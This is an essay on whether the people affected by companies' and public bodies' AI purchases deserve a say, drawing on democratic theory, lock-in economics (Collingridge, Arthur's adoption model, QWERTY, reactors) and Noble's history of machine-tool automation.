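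The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a different reason for treating some technical choices as public matters. In a 1980 essay, he argued that technologies are "ways of building order in our world" (quoted in *Langdon Winner. 'Do Artifacts Have Politics?'*, 2023). According to *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a blog post on the same essay, he compared important technical choices to laws because both set up a framework that can last for generations. People in a democracy expect a say in laws because laws settle how they will live together. If some technologies do the same for as long, people should have a say in them too.

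The case for requiring public consent is weaker for one company's software purchase than for a law. A law binds everyone in a country and courts enforce it, while the software affects only those who deal with the company, which can replace it next year. This difference matters less once most employers in an industry have bought similar systems. If they all screen applicants by the same criteria, those criteria work much like a licensing rule for the occupation, except that no legislature debated them. But no single buyer made that rule, so the comparison supports regulating the industry more than it supports a vote inside each company.

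### Ownership, contract and the right to leave

A defender of the company can argue that people may use their own property and make agreements with willing partners as they choose, so long as they respect other people's rights. The insurer owns its equipment, bought the software from a willing seller and hired agents who accepted its terms. On this view, outsiders have no claim to a say, and a law that gave them one would interfere with everyone's freedom, including that of agents who might prefer higher pay to more consultation.

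Anderson answers that the parties never negotiated most of those terms. A new employee typically gets a uniform or a mop and a time to show up. Corporate, property and employment law has already settled who gives the orders. A legislature that changes those rules is revising its own work, so she thinks it is a mistake to call the change interference with a private bargain. She compares these rules to the law that once gave husbands control over their wives' wages and movements. Women had consented to marry, but reforming marriage law did not violate their freedom of contract.

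Owning a thing also doesn't automatically bring authority over people. Feudal lords thought that owning land entitled them to govern whoever lived on it, and we no longer agree. Anderson notes that an ordinary landowner mostly tells others to keep out, and relies on the courts if they don't. A manager, by contrast, directs particular people for years. Owning the software gives the insurer a strong claim to decide how to store, copy and pay for it. But ownership doesn't settle whether the insurer may use the software to set people's pay, because that is a question about authority over them.

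The defender can instead rely on the right to leave. If people can easily go elsewhere, those who stay presumably accept the terms, and a company that treats them badly will lose them. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz even denied that employers have any special authority. In their view, an employer who tells a typist which letter to type is like a customer who tells a grocer which tuna to sell her, since either side can end the arrangement. But as both Anderson and González-Ricoy point out, a worker who quits gives up her own position without removing her boss from his.

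Because workers lose something by leaving, employers also have some power to worsen conditions without raising pay to compensate. Cetty adds that many defences of the right to quit assume full employment, which economies seldom have. Still, the right to leave matters. An engineer with three other offers needs less protection than a call-centre agent with none, even at the same company. González-Ricoy accepts that unchecked authority is less objectionable when workers can leave easily, but denies that this makes it acceptable in a relationship that lasts for years.

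### The case against democratising AI

"Democratising" AI sometimes just means giving more people access to it, as Cal State did. New Global Politics says this only partly realises democratic ideals, because democracy also requires a fair and equal way of making decisions. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) criticises the more demanding idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use.

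Himmelreich argues that wider participation is not worth demanding, because it neither meets a real need for legitimation nor remedies the injustices people complain of. Existing institutions already govern AI, he says, so new bodies would duplicate them. Participation takes time and money, and the most marginalised people have the least of both. Popular processes also have moral blind spots, and a vote is not the right remedy for an injustice such as discrimination. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

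Himmelreich holds that AI never has a pervasive impact on its own, because it is always part of an institution that already had the relevant powers. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that social networks and search engines have such influence only because of their algorithms. This is convincing about platforms, but Himmelreich seems closer to the truth about ordinary purchases, since a personnel department could reject applicants long before it bought any software. Even there, software may extend an old power so far that it becomes a different one, as it arguably does in the call centre.

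Wielinga and Buijsman also think that people should be heard even when listening to them does not improve the result. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable power. On this view, a company that designs a fair rota should still have consulted the people who work it. The argument has some force for people who work under a system every day. It is harder to believe that a caller wants to help choose the insurer's software, and she might reasonably prefer to leave that to a regulator.

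Himmelreich's most practical objection concerns resources, and his opponents partly concede it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern systems instead of designing them, since design takes more unpaid expertise. For people who cannot take part effectively, such as some benefit claimants who are too ill to work, they would look for other forms of representation. Masley raises a different concern in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warning against a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's true values and pushes minorities into going along. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough, and want oppressed groups to have their own representatives.

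In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) try to rebut eight common sceptical arguments, while accepting that democratisation may well have drawbacks. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Himmelreich also wants democratic control of AI, but through public institutions. That works only if those institutions have made decisions about the systems that companies buy.

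### Whether the legislature has already decided

A defender of the company can accept that power over people needs democratic authorisation and argue that companies already have it. Citizens elect a legislature, which makes laws on employment, discrimination and data protection and leaves companies free within them. A company that buys AI lawfully is using a freedom that the public chose to give it through its representatives. The philosopher Christopher McMahon, whom González-Ricoy quotes, makes a similar argument about workplaces. If a democratic state concludes that firms serve the public good best when employees have little or no control over them, employees have a weaker complaint about lacking that control.

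General permission does not require legislators to have considered every product. When a parliament permits people to drive, it doesn't approve each journey. General permission is useful because it covers cases that nobody foresaw, and few people think companies needed a public vote to adopt the spreadsheet legitimately. If every new tool needed its own authorisation, companies would face long delays and parliament would have little time for other work.

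González-Ricoy replies that power can have a democratic origin and still be undemocratic. If voters chose a president for life with unlimited powers, the choice might be legitimate, but the president would still be a dictator. Likewise, nobody thinks that towns can do without elections because the national parliament has them. He is right that authorisation does not remove every complaint. But McMahon could say that the voters knew about the complaint and decided to put up with it, which leaves the question of whether they did.

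Wielinga and Buijsman argue that legislatures often have not agreed to the uses of AI that their laws leave open. They imagine a law that allows only generative AI systems that watermark their output. It would be odd to conclude that the legislature had agreed to let companies replace their translators with watermarked AI, when it had considered only how to recognise machine-made text. On their view, a law settles a matter only if it forbids or explicitly allows it. Where it does neither, anything with a dominating influence on people's lives needs further democratic decision-making. Requiring explicit permission seems too demanding as a general rule, since companies rely on general permission for almost everything they do. But the example does show that a legislature can regulate one aspect of a technology without deciding about the rest.

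Anderson's point about the origins of employers' power complicates matters, because it means that the law had already given employers control over whatever the contract leaves out. She concludes that the public is entitled to change this rule. A defender can reply that legislators have known about the rule and kept it for generations, which is about as clear a decision as one could ask for. That seems right about the power to give orders, but it is less clear that legislators also accepted constant automated scoring. For most of that time, employers' power was limited in practice because supervisors could watch only a few people at once. No statute mentioned this limit, so software removes it without any change in the law.

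A legislature's silence can be a decision. Suppose a parliament debates a bill requiring a person to review every automated job rejection, hears from employers and jobseekers, and votes it down. An applicant rejected by a machine the next year may still think the law unjust, but she can't say that nobody considered the matter, so her complaint is mainly against the law. If parliament instead passed its last employment act twenty years ago and has not discussed the subject since, we can infer almost nothing from its silence.

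Fung and Gray open by illustrating the difference with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas tries to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The state government doesn't intervene because of its libertarian views, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Texas has arguably made a decision, even if it is a bad one. The billionaire can't claim the federal government's permission, because it hasn't decided anything.

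Governments also often fail to notice real purchases, sometimes because the details are kept from the public. Taylor describes a 2019 agreement that gave Amazon access to material from Britain's National Health Service. The health department withheld parts of the contract to protect Amazon's commercial interests. When someone asked Frontex, the EU's border agency, for documents on its projects to track migration with big data, it found 28 and refused to release 27 of them on similar grounds. Voters can't be said to have accepted terms they were not allowed to read. Private purchases are usually even less visible, since companies seldom have to answer requests for documents.

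Lobbying raises a harder problem, because a legislature's authority depends on citizens having roughly equal influence over it. In her preface to Cetty's paper, Anderson recalls that local health authorities tried to close meatpacking plants during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the owners lobbied the Trump administration to order the plants to stay open. Taylor reports that company representatives made up most of the EU's 52-member expert group on AI ethics, whose recommendations did not rule out any use of AI. Lobbying does not by itself invalidate a decision, since companies know things that legislators need to hear, and unions and charities lobby too. But if a legislature stays silent because employers had a hundred meetings with ministers and jobseekers had none, its silence has much less authority.

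Legislatures are also short of time. A vendor can release a new feature any week, while a bill may take years, so a legislature's silence in a technology's first months is very weak evidence of approval. Silence is stronger evidence once legislators have known about a practice for some time, but by then it may have become too expensive to remove, and leaving it alone for that reason is also a poor kind of approval.

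General law gives a company enough authority for purchases that leave its power over people largely unchanged. When a purchase gives the company significant new power over people who cannot easily leave, it should have more specific authority, such as a law that covers the practice, a regulator's rule, or an agreement with the people affected or their representatives. It will often be unclear which kind of purchase a company is making, but a company that wants to avoid a dispute over this can always consult the people affected first.

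### Buyers that act for the public

A company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, while a public authority needs a legal basis for what it does to people. German constitutional law, for instance, requires a statute before the state interferes with anyone's freedom or property. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) draw on an influential theory that officials' decisions are democratically legitimate only if, among other things, they serve the democratic lawmaker's aims. An accurate and efficient system could still fail this condition. For example, if parliament created a benefit to keep people out of poverty and a council's software mostly discourages them from applying, the council can't defend the software by pointing to the money saved.

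Elections give residents some control over public bodies, but that control may not extend to what those bodies buy. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities which found that civil servants often introduced algorithms without a policy choice by elected politicians. Residents usually cannot switch to another council, and a public body may be able to cut off their income or send inspectors to their homes. A public purchase that affects people's rights therefore needs clearer authority than a similar private one, even though the buyer is formally more democratic. Contracting the work out does not change this. Taylor argues that a company whose aims differ from the government's cannot rely on the government's legitimacy.

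This applies to power over residents and not to everything a public body buys. A council needs no special mandate for better printers.

### A spelling tool and a hiring system

Suppose an architecture firm with thirty employees buys a tool that corrects spelling in emails. The employees can ignore its suggestions, and their clients will hardly notice it. Nobody's important interests are at stake, and the firm gains no power over anyone, so every argument for a public say is weak. The firm needs no authority beyond general law. Asking the staff would still be good management, since they may know of a better tool.

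The case would be different if the tool also recorded how many errors each employee made and the partners used the totals in pay reviews. The same product would then give the partners a new kind of power over their staff. The use of a system needs authorising, and a buyer can change that use long after the purchase.

Suppose that a company with most of the jobs in a remote town buys a system that reads applications and rejects four-fifths of them before a person sees any. An applicant's livelihood may depend on the result, but she is neither an employee who can quit nor a customer who can buy elsewhere. She also has no vote in a works council, the elected body that represents employees in some countries. If she applies again, the same system will probably reject her for the same reason, whereas before the company bought it, a second manager might have hired her after the first turned her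 down.

The main employer in a town may have fair arguments for letting software reject job applicants without human review, but they don't show that it should decide this alone. It has always chosen whom to hire, and the software may be less prejudiced than its managers, in which case some people will get jobs they would not have got before. Those people have interests too, and they won't know to speak up for the software at a public meeting. These are reasons to take care over who gets a say. Discrimination law protects applicants against some kinds of unfair rejection, but that doesn't mean a legislature has considered whether a town's main employer may use software this way.

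People's claim to a say is strongest when a system has considerable power over them and they have no good way to avoid it. The claim would be much weaker if a café in a large city bought the same hiring system, because an applicant could try the café next door. If the dominant employer bought only the spelling tool, the tool would have little power that needed public consent. But if every café in the city used the hiring system, the applicant would be nearly as stuck as in the remote town, even though no single café would be powerful enough to blame.

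Job applicants could not sensibly have a veto over an employer's purchase of hiring software, since they would want different things and the employer has to hire somebody. They could still have influence through a law on automated hiring, a union or jobseekers' organisation that the company must consult, or a right to have a person reconsider a rejection.

### Four tests

Taylor adapts five questions that the British politician Tony Benn liked to ask powerful people: what power they had, where they got it, in whose interests they used it, to whom they were accountable and how the public could get rid of them. Of technology companies, she asks, among other things, whether the public can see and contest their contracts and whether their involvement has a time limit. For enterprise purchases, the arguments above lead to four tests of any channel meant to give people a say.

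The test of information is whether the people affected know about a system beforehand. Silence from a legislature, an employee or a patient means little if they did not know about the practice. People also need this knowledge to organise. The philosopher John Dewey, whom Taylor cites, thought that a policy creates a public that can contest it, but that the people it affects directly seldom see its effects clearly. The people a purchase affects should learn of it early enough to object while the buyer can still change its mind.

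People have influence over a decision only if they can change or stop it. An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), described by Wielinga and Buijsman, suggests that people notice whether they have this power. Explaining how an algorithm divided goods among a group did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps they valued being able to object, or perhaps they found that the algorithm's division was hard to improve. Either way, the experiment measured whether people thought the process was fair, which is closer to acceptance than to legitimacy.

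A channel passes the coverage test if it reaches everyone whom the system seriously affects. A body that represents employees may serve the call-centre agents well but do nothing for the callers or for rejected job applicants. A public meeting is open to all of them in principle, but people with two jobs or small children are less likely to come. Himmelreich's worry about resources matters most here, because a channel that only the well-off can use may leave everyone else worse off than having no channel at all.

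A purchase passes the test of reversibility if the buyer can still undo it once people have seen how the system works. Reversibility matters because even a well-informed and fairly represented public cannot foresee every effect of a purchase and will sometimes agree to a mistake. It also matters for people who had no say at the start, such as later employees. In South Africa, a court challenge established that Cash Paymaster Services had engaged in corrupt practices, yet the company kept its contract because millions of people depended on it for their welfare payments.

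## How early purchases make a technology hard to change

A buyer can undo a purchase most easily in the first few weeks, when it knows least about how the system affects people. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

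One reason a technology becomes hard to change, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and groups with an interest in keeping it then get in the way of controlling it. In the insurer's first month of scoring calls, the head of operations could switch the software off with one email, but nobody would know yet whether it marked down agents with strong accents. Two years later there would be thousands of scores to check for this, but the bonus scheme would depend on them, the supervisors who used to listen to calls might have left, and agents with high scores would have a reason to defend the software.

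Collingridge put little faith in prediction. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep more than one option open. He called the expense of correcting a mistake its control cost. Control costs tend to be high for technologies that take years to build, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and special infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and big irrigation schemes.

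### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur worked out how a few early choices can settle a market even if every buyer chooses rationally. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he assumes that a technology improves as more buyers adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience. He had set out the details in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

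Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once and keeps what it chose. Half the buyers are of type R and half of type S. If n_A buyers have already adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the next buyer gets:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

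The constants a and b are what technologies A and B are worth to a buyer before anyone else has adopted them, and r and s are how much each earlier adoption adds to that value. R buyers initially prefer A (a_R > b_R), and S buyers initially prefer B (b_S > a_S).

An S buyer gives up on B once A pays more, which happens when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B,

or, rearranged,

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

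R buyers already prefer A, so everyone now buys A. Each purchase adds to A's lead, so no later S buyer has a reason to choose B. By the same reasoning, everyone buys B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r. This is lock-in, where earlier adoption makes a technology hard to replace, even for those who would prefer another.

Suppose that r and s are both 1, and that each buyer's favourite is worth 10 at the start and the other technology 8. S buyers then switch to A once its lead exceeds 2. If the first three buyers are all of type R, every later buyer chooses A. The chance that the first three buyers are of the same type is one in four, and lock-in takes nine purchases on average, assuming that buyers stick with their favourite when the payoffs are equal. Lock-in takes longer if each adoption adds less. In the version of the model in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, each adoption adds only 0.1,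 so the lead has to exceed 20, which takes 441 purchases on average.

Suppose the market has settled on A, and a government then decides it would rather have B. To win over the next R buyer, it must make up the difference between 10 + n_A and 8 + n_B, which is 2 plus A's lead. For an S buyer, the difference is 4 less.

| A's lead | Payment to move the next R buyer to B | Payment to move the next S buyer to B |
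|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 100 | 102 | 98 |

Holding the debate late raises the payment from 5 to 102, even if people reach the same conclusion as they would have earlier. At a lead of 100, the government would also have to pay 98 buyers in a row before S buyers stopped preferring A, at a total cost of about 5,000. At a lead of 3, a single payment of 1 or 5 would be enough. Arthur concludes that small subsidies to a technology that has lost achieve nothing, whereas large ones may drive out the one that won.

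The model simplifies by assuming that buyers can't wait, that they ignore what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Lock-in also depends on returns that keep rising as more buyers adopt a technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the best dam sites run out, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of wider adoption level off.

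### Power stations and submarines

Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for its submarines and did a lot to develop it. When a market for civilian nuclear power emerged, light water had a large head start. By the time other designs were ready, it was too well established for them to catch up.

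The evidence from the 1950s could not have settled which reactor design was best for power stations. A 1954 comparison estimated that electricity would cost 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour from one light-water design and 10.3 from a reactor using sodium and graphite. The comparison warned that even this gap might be within the margin of uncertainty.

Manufacturers then made light-water reactors easy to buy. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had both worked on the Navy's reactors, offered electricity companies contracts that fixed the price before construction and left the manufacturer to pay any unforeseen costs. Electricity from one station, announced in 1963, was expected to cost 60% less than the US Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American electricity companies ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Buyers were relying heavily on forecasts.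 In 1968 the average new order was for 926 megawatts, but the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200. The manufacturers claimed enormous savings from each larger generation of reactors, but these claims proved far from true.

Experience made later reactors cheaper, as Arthur's model requires. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of future plants by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. But if the gains shrank that fast, learning can't be the whole explanation. American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types that had been tested in the United States. European governments were also willing to drop their own designs, which reassured American buyers, whose orders in turn reassured the Europeans.

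Light-water reactors still dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, although gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to do so in the first years of civilian nuclear power. It is less clear whether light water was a worse choice. Cowan describes it as widely considered inferior, and heavy-water reactors had a better operating record. But the gap narrows considerably in comparisons of national averages, and the rival designs never had as much money or experience behind them. Cowan's study is good evidence that an early buyer, the Navy, determined which design won, but weaker evidence that the Navy chose badly. The Navy needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine. People who later lived near power stations or paid for their electricity had other concerns, such as cost and safety, and the Navy had no particular reason to ask them.

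### Whether markets get stuck with the wrong technology

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. Engineers soon found ways to prevent jamming with any layout, but QWERTY survived. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) attributes its survival to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard from the start.

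In David's explanation, firms bought the typewriters, but the skill belonged to the typists. A firm had little reason to retrain a typist who could take her new skill to another employer, so it bought the keyboard that most typists knew. New typists then learned the keyboard that most firms had. Typewriter makers could switch layouts more cheaply than typists could, so the makers adapted to the typists. David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

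*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Puffert agrees that it discredited the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak. The ergonomic studies it cites give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6%, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage at about 10%. Neither figure seems large enough to justify retraining everyone. But Puffert notes that the paper never addressed David's account of how typing instruction helped QWERTY win. Early events probably did determine which keyboard we use, and probably did little harm by it.

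Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, that harmful lock-in is rare. They accept that early choices often last. Sometimes this does no harm, as when someone parts his hair on the left for life because he once happened to. Sometimes people later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. The paper counts a lasting choice as a market failure only if people rejected a better alternative that was known and feasible at the time. This should seldom happen, because someone could usually make money by correcting the mistake.

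Another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, illustrates the disagreement. Technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer, and B is worth only 4. But B improves three times as fast, and after 90 adoptions it would be worth 31 while A would be worth 19. Since each buyer considers only the present value, everyone chooses A and nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) adds some experimental support for their side. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in the laboratory for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, although a lifetime of typing habits or a half-built power station is difficult to reproduce there.

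David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects that this reasoning is circular. If we assume that someone would have corrected any serious mistake, nothing that lasts can count as one, whatever the evidence. A change that would benefit everyone may also be unprofitable for any one firm to begin. He adds that the sceptics should bear the burden of proving that the losses are small. The charge of circularity is stronger than this argument about the burden of proof, since anyone who makes a claim about the size of the losses ought to support it.

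Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case than the keyboard. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who found that replacing the railways' small, antiquated wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Yet the wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. Many wagons belonged to the mines, regulation protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Another historian has argued that the small wagons were convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them. Liebowitz and Margolis could still argue that changing the ownership rules earlier would have cost more than it was worth, a question Scott did not examine.

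The dispute is mostly about efficiency, but a purchase can be efficient to keep even if the people it harms never had a say in it. The payoffs in Arthur's model all go to buyers. Suppose each adoption of A also does 50 worth of harm to people who buy nothing. When A leads by 3, an R buyer who is moved to B loses 5, and the move prevents 50 worth of harm. When A leads by 100, the buyer loses 102, which is more than the harm prevented, so an economist might rightly advise against the move. The people harmed could still object that they had no say earlier, when the buyer would have lost only 5.

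Liebowitz and Margolis also see no real inefficiency in mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. Collingridge's dilemma is largely about such mistakes. Perhaps nobody is to blame for them, but people have good reason to want a way to correct them once they become apparent.

### What makes an AI purchase hard to undo

A chatbot subscription seems easy to reverse by Collingridge's standards. The buyer doesn't have to construct anything and can let the subscription lapse if the product disappoints. Reversing the purchase becomes harder mostly because of what the organisation does around the software after buying it.

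To be useful, an AI system often needs access to an organisation's files, customer records and other software, and someone has to set up each connection and check that it is secure. Instructions that staff write for one model may work less well with another. A hospital that replaces a diagnostic tool has to test the new one on its own patients. In the call centre, a new vendor's scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones, so the insurer would have to explain to its agents why a score of 80 no longer earned a bonus.

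Contracts can add to these costs, for instance by committing the buyer for several years or making it expensive to export data. A buyer that must pay until the end of the term saves nothing by dropping the product early. Opponents can also organise around a contract's end date, as they did at Cal State. The university has now signed for three years, so they will have to wait until 2029 for the next end date.

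Switching costs also help explain cheap introductory deals. Suppose a council uses software to sort benefit claims, and moving to an equally good rival would cost £60,000 in data transfer, testing and training. If the council expects to need the software for three more years, its vendor can charge up to £20,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save the council money. A vendor that foresees this can afford to offer a discount of up to £60,000 to win the contract. If several vendors compete this way, the discount may offset the later markup and leave the council no worse off. But the people who claim benefits don't get the discount, and they are left with a system that is harder to remove.

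Cal State's renewal costs roughly 15% more per year than its first contract, while the University of California, which signed six months later, pays less than a tenth as much. These prices are consistent with vendors charging established customers more than new ones, but the two universities may not be getting the same service, and prices may have fallen in between.

OpenAI's discounted offer to California's state agencies makes it very cheap to start. If the half-price usage ends, the same amount of use will cost twice as much. An agency could still cut back, but by then its staff may rely on the product in their daily work. The fixed-price reactor contracts of the 1960s similarly attracted buyers before anyone knew what the stations would cost.

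Early discounts are also how Liebowitz and Margolis expect a better technology to overtake a worse one. This can work, but any vendor with enough money can offer discounts, whether or not its product is better. Even a product that is better for the buyer may be worse for the people it is used on.

Staff cuts are probably harder to reverse than contracts. Suppose an insurer dismisses ten of its twenty claims assessors because software now does the first assessment. If the insurer later loses confidence in the software, it has to recruit ten people and perhaps train them for a year, while still paying for the software or letting claims pile up. Most of the dismissed assessors will have found other work. Those who stayed may be out of practice if they have spent two years approving the software's suggestions, and recent recruits may never have assessed a claim from scratch.

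Few businesses have gone this far, judging by the Census Bureau's survey. But a firm can lose skills without cutting jobs, and it may not notice until the system fails.

### Changing vendor and giving up AI

Being tied to one AI vendor is different from being tied to using AI at all, and ties to a vendor may be fairly weak. People give most chatbots instructions in ordinary language, so someone who has learned to use one can usually manage another, whereas a QWERTY typist had to relearn how to type on a Dvorak keyboard. Developers can also write software that sends the same request to any of several vendors' models. The ties are stronger where AI is a feature of a larger product, such as a hospital's records system, because changing the AI may mean replacing the whole product.

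A buyer that has lost skills and dismissed staff comes to depend on AI in general. The insurer that let ten assessors go might replace its vendor within a few months, but it would still need another vendor's software. Competition among vendors could strengthen this dependence by keeping AI cheaper than rehiring people. Competition would also do little for a claimant who objects to any software assessing her claim.

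How often firms switch models is therefore only a partial measure of lock-in. A firm may change vendors every year and still be unable to work without AI, or stay with one vendor simply because it likes the product. A more informative measure would be how many firms have tried to give a task back to people, and how difficult and expensive that was. We can't learn this from the recent rise in AI use among US businesses, because that figure is net of any firms that stopped.

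Arthur's model can also represent this choice if A is using AI for a task and B is having people do it. In the basic version, adoptions of A do not reduce the value of B. But human skills decline as firms choose AI, because training courses close and experienced workers retire. Suppose each adoption of either option also lowers the other's value by 1. A's lead then has twice the effect, so S buyers choose A once its lead is more than 1 instead of 2. A firm that would rather employ people may find that few applicants still know how to do the work.

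Other organisations' choices can also more directly make it harder for an organisation to work the way it wants. Puffert describes research on farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but often can't, because pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the insects. Similarly, an employer might want a person to read every job application, but if applicants start using AI to send out ten times as many, the employer may no longer have enough people to read them.

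None of this makes AI adoption irreversible. Legislatures have restricted technologies that employers already used, such as lie detectors, and a firm can rebuild lost skills if it is willing to pay. Lock-in is also not always bad. If software finds tumours that a hospital's doctors used to miss, few patients will mind that the hospital would struggle to stop using it.

A buyer that isn't sure can also pay to keep its options open. A council with twenty caseworkers could have two of them decide a tenth of all benefit claims, chosen at random, without the software. The council would save less money, but it would keep people who know how to do the job. It could also compare their decisions with the software's, which might reveal wrongful refusals within months. This would ease both sides of Collingridge's dilemma, since the council would learn about problems sooner and could fix them more cheaply.

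The comparison would be of limited use to claimants if only the council saw it. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge on similar grounds. He wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how to make sure more powerful groups listened to them.

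## Machine tools and genetically modified seed, adopted before public debate

In two American cases, the people affected would have been easy to identify in advance. Automatic machine tools were going to change machinists' jobs, and genetically modified (GM) crops were going to be in everyone's food. Aircraft companies adopted the tools and farmers adopted the crops without asking these people, and most of the public argument came later.

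### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists controlled them with cranks and levers, judging the cut by eye, ear and touch. Machine shops mostly made small batches, so they had no use for the single-purpose automatic equipment of a car factory. They needed machines that could run by themselves and still switch from one part to another.

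The historian David Noble (1979) explains in *Social choice in machine design* that getting the instructions for cutting a part onto a tape was harder than controlling the machine's movements, which engineers had experience with from building devices to aim guns during the war.

By 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms had a solution called record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the system recorded the machine's motions on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced identical parts, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The method required a good machinist but no programmers or computers.

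With numerical control, a programmer prepared the machine's instructions from the engineer's drawing, so no machinist had to demonstrate the work. The programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. He passed most of the research to engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had a milling machine working three years later.

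### The Air Force as buyer

Manufacturers showed little interest in numerical control at first. The Air Force and MIT campaigned for it until 1953, but only one company invested its own money. In 1955, the promoters persuaded the Air Force to order numerically controlled machine tools for its stockpile instead of the template-tracing machines it had planned to buy. At the time, the only fully numerically controlled machine was in the MIT laboratory.

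The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of these machines in the factories of aircraft companies and their suppliers. It also paid the companies to learn how to use them. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

The aircraft companies therefore adopted machines that somebody else had paid for. Many also had cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a firm's costs and adds a profit, so they had little reason to ask for anything cheaper. The Air Force wanted machines that could cut complicated aircraft parts by moving a tool along as many as five axes. It also pushed the industry to standardise on APT, a programming language that could handle such parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Senior managers at several aircraft companies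 overruled staff who preferred their own simpler languages. Small machine shops that could not afford APT lost the chance to do military work, and Noble thinks the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

Congress had approved the Air Force's budget, so the purchase had some democratic authority. But the decision that mattered was made in a line of a stockpiling order, and nothing in Noble's account suggests that anyone consulted the machinists or the small shops about it.

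### Noble's case that managers wanted control

Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011) that numerical control won partly because it took control of production away from machinists. He meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. Machinists had long limited how fast they worked, to protect their piece rates or to make the work last, and managers could do little about it while only machinists knew how to run the machines.

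Noble's evidence includes the timing of General Electric's automation project, which the company's engineers began in secret soon after machinists led the 1946 strike, the biggest in its history. Parsons deliberately kept his own work from the union at his plant. Noble also interviewed engineers who had worked on both systems, one of whom told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, whereas numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management". Potential customers who saw record-playback demonstrated complained that they wanted a machine that followed their instructions rather than copied their actions.

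Noble also describes a plant where managers let the operators of numerically controlled machines work without foremen or a punch clock. Absenteeism and scrap fell, but managers ended the experiment after a few years. The company said the bonuses would cost too much if the scheme spread. A union official said managers were losing control of the workforce.

The interviews are good evidence that managers liked having control, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have bought record-playback. Interviewees were recalling decisions from up to thirty years before, and the Air Force had destroyed or lost vital records by the time Noble began his research.

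### The economic explanations

Noble concedes much of the economic case. Record-playback could not make the four- and five-axis parts the Air Force wanted, because a machinist could not make the first one by hand. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and the fixtures that hold a part in place, which were expensive to make and store. Noble says he emphasises control because other histories leave it out.

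*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired Noble's book but faulted it for disregarding economic explanations. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, called his approach dogmatic.

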